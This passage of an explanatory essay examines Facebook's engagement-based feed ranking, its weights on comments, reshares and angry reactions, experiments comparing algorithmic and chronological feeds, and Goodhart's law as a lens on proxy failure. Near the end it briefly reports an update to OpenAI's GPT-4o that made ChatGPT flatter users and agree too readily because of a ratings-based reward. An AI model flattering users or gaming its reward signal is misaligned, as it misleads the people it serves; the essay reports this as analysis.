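After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The cut may not explain all of the improvement, since Metz reports that the changes to MSI planned for that fall also included new weights for other reactions and a filter for deleted and single-character comments.

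Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was working to reduce the spread of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. In Meta's ranking, a predicted angry reaction once counted as much as five likes but now counts against a post.

### The dispute over fixes

Reshares were harder to deal with. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of deep reshares, arguing that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. Others focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its role for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

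The change depended on software that could recognize civic posts, and the software missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. In the post on "big levers", Facebook staff therefore planned a one-month test of measures that didn't depend on a post's subject. It would cover most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3 percent of users divided among three measures and another 1 percent as a control group. The first measure removed downstream share predictions for all posts. The second slowed posts moving quickly along a chain of reshares, and the third demoted posts that had gone through at least two reshares. Facebook was already using the third in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where staff said it reduced inflammatory content. A colleague pointed out that the data on reshare depth linked in the post came only from the United States.

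In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that the downstream change be extended beyond civic and health posts. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote in a memo afterwards. He was open to testing the idea, but she added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition was hard to meet because MSI gave points for reshares and for the comments they attracted. A change that discouraged reshares would tend to lower MSI even if users were happier without them. Cutting the weight of the angry reaction had not reduced activity, but nobody could expect the same of a change aimed at reshares.

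Facebook could also demote individual posts, but this didn't always work. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Nieman Lab reports that a demotion could halve a post's score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

### Political posts since 2021

Facebook began testing showing people less political content in February 2021. On 31 August it announced that some of these tests would put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback (Stepanov and Gupta 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Facebook applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022, and in April 2023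 it said it was giving more weight to predictions based on surveys. It said political content made up less than 3 percent of what people saw.

Meta reversed course in January 2025. *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed* (Combs, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg saying in a video, "We're bringing back civic content." Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company treats political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts that people don't follow, though users can choose to see fewer of them.

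The policy doesn't mention the weights on comments and shares. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, a commentary from January 2025, asked whether Meta would restore those weights for political posts, and whether it would drop the limits on reshare chains that it had used in Ethiopia. Meta still uses some form of downstream prediction, estimating how much further engagement a share will bring, but its list of predictions doesn't show whether this applies to political posts.

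Two studies have measured what happened to news and politicians over this period, but neither separates the effect of the lower weights on comments and shares from the effects of Meta's other changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 US news organizations fell by 78 percent between 2021 and 2024. Reactions to 21 non-news Pages rose over the same period, so a general decline in Facebook use is an unlikely explanation. Reactions to news rose again after the reversal, especially for low-quality sources, but the data end in mid-February 2025, about five weeks after Meta's announcement.

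Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, followed Italian politicians until November 2025. Average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell from about 53,000 to 15,000, then recovered to 35,000 after the reversal. Accounts that Giglietto labels extremist, many of them hostile to vaccines and the mainstream media, lost only 24 percent of their views per post by the low point. They also posted about 60 percent more often, so their total weekly views rose by 14 percent while the politicians' fell.

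## Was engagement a bad proxy for what users value?

Facebook's staff found that posts with high engagement were often angry or false, but this doesn't settle how well engagement tracks what users value. People usually approach that question through Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, for whom the law is named, wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control.

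*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four variants that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect metric. In the simplest model, a post's score on the metric is its value plus random noise, so choosing high-scoring posts selects for both. If value and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a post that scores 10 points above average will be only about 5 points above average in value. The highest-scoring post is still the best choice available, so this kind of noise makes the top posts less valuable than their scores suggest, but it doesn't make the ranking harmful. *Some Comments on "Goodhart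 Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this at all.

Comments are a worse case because people also comment on posts that infuriate them, which makes the error systematic rather than random. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for metrics with several causes, only some of which relate to the goal. If a post scores higher because it makes readers miserable, the metric's error grows as the post's value to them falls, and giving comments more weight can make the feed worse.

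Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary cases breaks down at very high scores. Facebook based its 2018 weights partly on what feedback people found meaningful to give and receive, then applied them to posts with thousands of comments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that used survey answers about whether posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent, "good" posts were less common than average and "bad" posts more common. However, reach isn't the same as score, and a viral post also reaches people it wasn't meant for, who may rate it more harshly.

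*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out when a metric's top scores become actively misleading. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If they follow a power law, in which a few values dwarf the rest, and have a thicker tail than the goal, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Facebook's scores had extremes, with a few reaching a billion, but it is unknown whether their errors had this distribution.

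In causal Goodhart, whoever controls the system raises the metric in a way that doesn't raise the goal. MSI may be an example. It slowed the fall in comments. But Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and compared users with a group that had gone without the change for six months, it found no difference in general well-being. Another test that year found a 0.5 percent increase in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Both tests had control groups, unlike the surveys in which many users said their feeds had got worse. The comparisons provide little evidence that MSI made users better off or that it made the average user much worse off.

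Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The Polish party that said it had made its posts more negative fits this pattern, because it changed its posts to suit the metric. So do the operators in Kosovo and Macedonia who ran many of the most popular US Pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans, according to a 2019 analysis by Jeff Allen. They mainly reposted copied content that already had high engagement.

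### The 2020 election experiments

If ranking by engagement does harm, turning it off should help. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, they showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first and left the others on the usual ranking. The samples included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

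Time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. People saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 70 percent. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party.

In a companion study, the team removed reshares for three months from the feeds of a random group within a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users. People in that group saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news. Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who wrote that these changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge." According to Cunningham and colleagues,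 the experiments typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ).

Engagement ranking may not explain why Facebook's usual feed showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological one. The usual ranking also included demotions and other quality measures, and the study compared newest-first order with that whole system. The study also mostly measured political attitudes, and people can dislike a post without changing their politics.

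Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also objected that the experiment's paper left out 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking. Meta made these changes during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain much of the algorithmic feed's apparent advantage.

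How much the emergency changes affected the comparison depends on assumptions. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithmic share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.78, of the chronological share. It would still have been lower, but by about 22 percent. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency period covered only part of the experiment.

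The original researchers replied in an eLetter, Courthouse News reported. They had already acknowledged in the paper that the results might have been different under another ranking system. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The caveat is fair, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system changed during the study.

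*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for caution. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had been using the algorithmic feed, even though that group was three times as large.

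One explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was switched off. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't show that it never had one. On polarization, however, Gauthier and colleagues agree with the Meta study. They found no significant effect in either direction.

### What users say they want

The most direct test of engagement as a proxy was done on Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets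 like each one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Author is hostile to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |

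Overall, engagement ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted, but for political tweets it did worse than no ranking.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed by choosing the tweets each person most wanted from that person's pool of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People may prefer to read insults aimed at their opponents. However, the pool was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

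*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts X promoted with users' answers about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. The sample was 715 Americans in September and October 2024. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with the values expressed by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranking amplified. The correlation with amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

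The likes and reposts people gave matched their values fairly well. Replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts they want to argue with. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with a post and the system then shows them more like it, but they haven't tested this causally. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement events, and their data on personal engagement had 961 events from 149 people.

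### Reranking the feed

Researchers can now change a feed without the platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts as the page loads. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A large language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. After three days of normal use, the extension changed participants' feeds for a week. For some, it moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes down the feed, and for others it added more of them.

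People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in US polarization. Both effects were larger than those in the Meta experiments, possibly because the extension targeted hostile posts instead of replacing the whole ranking.

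The trial found no significant change in engagement when people saw fewer hostile posts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds that a platform could make this change without losing engagement. People liked 4.15 percent of posts instead of 4.96 percent and reshared 0.46 percent instead of 0.74 percent. A study of this size can't distinguish those differences from chance, but they would matter a great deal to a company if they were real.

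A longer trial is more reassuring. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month experiment around the 2024 election on three platforms, including Facebook. It assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or one of five alternative rankings, and found that changing the ranking could reduce polarization without reducing engagement. However, the experiment used a browser extension, which can only work with posts the platform has already sent and can't affect how publishers behave.

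### What carries over to Facebook

Facebook and X both rank posts with a weighted sum of predicted actions, and both gave replies or comments far more weight than likes, so the problem with replies on X is a good reason to doubt the 30 points that Facebook gave a significant comment in 2018. But Facebook's metric discounted interactions between strangers, and comments between people who know each other are probably friendlier than the average reply on X.

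The feeds also differ in how much political content they contain. In Piccardi and colleagues' sample, which excluded people who saw almost no politics, about 32 percent of the posts people viewed were political or social. Facebook's own figure for political content in 2023 was under 3 percent. If engagement is a poor proxy mainly for politics, most of a typical Facebook feed would be unaffected, though the political posts could still matter a lot to elections.

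Ranking by stated preference can either favor a user's own group or reduce exposure to it. On Facebook, Agan and others found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own findings on Twitter, where stated preferences favored the user's own political side.

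### Other targets

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a theoretical explanation of why users click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection. They model each user as having an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". The impulsive side can keep someone scrolling through posts that the reflective side doesn't value, so a long session may bring little benefit. In the model, changes to a platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit. In other cases, higher engagement does make users happier, and a platform may not be able to tell from its logs alone which case applies. Milli and colleagues note that the model suggests ways for a platform to check whether it is serving users' impulsive side at the expense of their reflective side.

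Survey answers are the obvious alternative to engagement, and Facebook already predicts them. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Their paper draws on leaked documents and a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4 percent of the variation in answers.

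People also answer the survey questions "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently, and on five-point scales they mostly choose 4 or 5. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the "good for the world" question because its answers matched existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey results partly reflected a judgment that staff had already made.

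Quality ratings avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what each viewer wants. Facebook tested their value by removing some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users viewed about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell 0.5 percent in the first three weeks, but after three months it had more than recovered. In both cases, a short test would have wrongly favored the lower-quality ranking.

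But someone has to define quality. One of Facebook's measures, a website's centrality in the network of links, would tend to favor established sites over good new ones. Another option is to reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. In an internal study of comments in 2020, Facebook found that content with a politically diverse audience tended to be of higher quality. That approach could work well for arguments about taxes but badly for a minority group's news, which may be valuable to its members and of no interest to anyone else.

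Long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, seems closer to a considered choice than a click is. Engagement ranking does well by this standard. Several platforms told the workshop that users with chronological feeds spent less time on the site and were less likely to keep using it, and that these effects lasted for months or years. Retention is hard to optimize directly because it takes months to measure and can't easily be traced to one post. It is also a proxy for what users value, since people may return out of habit, because their friends and local groups are on Facebook, or because they want to quit but can't.

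### A flawed target or flawed incentives?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On one reading, Facebook's feed is a simple alignment failure, because the company gave the system the wrong goal and the system pursued it. The models favored angry posts, without being programmed to, because those posts got comments and comments earned points. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this reading, because in it even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can fail by inferring what they want from how they behave.

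OpenAI described a similar failure in May 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept this sycophancy in check.

On the other reading, the fault lay with management. Facebook's staff reported the harms, and Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the downstream MSI change if it meant a material loss of MSI. Engagement may also have been a good proxy for what the company wanted. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out that most platforms earn their money from advertising, so they need users to see or click on as many ads as possible. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. If Facebook's goal was revenue, the algorithm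 served that goal well, but the goal was badly aligned with users' interests.

Platforms' reliance on engagement can be overstated. Most large platforms accept some loss of short-run engagement in return for quality, and Instagram policy staff argue in Lawfare that their systems do not focus solely on engagement. Facebook also cut the angry reaction's weight to zero and reduced the role of comments and shares for political posts.

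The two explanations fit different periods. When Facebook chose its weights at the end of 2017, it could not have known all their effects. By 2020 it knew about the problem with reshares and had a partial remedy, so ignorance was no longer a good explanation. Bagchi and colleagues note that some employees also said Facebook withdrew its emergency election measures for the sake of growth.

The case therefore supports a limited lesson about alignment. A poorly chosen target produced effects that its designers didn't intend, as alignment researchers would expect. But the system didn't hide those effects or resist correction, and engineers could change the weights whenever managers agreed.

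Courts have since given Meta other reasons to change its products. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, and a Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube included $3 million in damages and a recommended $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement's headline terms include "stronger child-safety measures" for Facebook and Instagram but state no limit on ranking by engagement.
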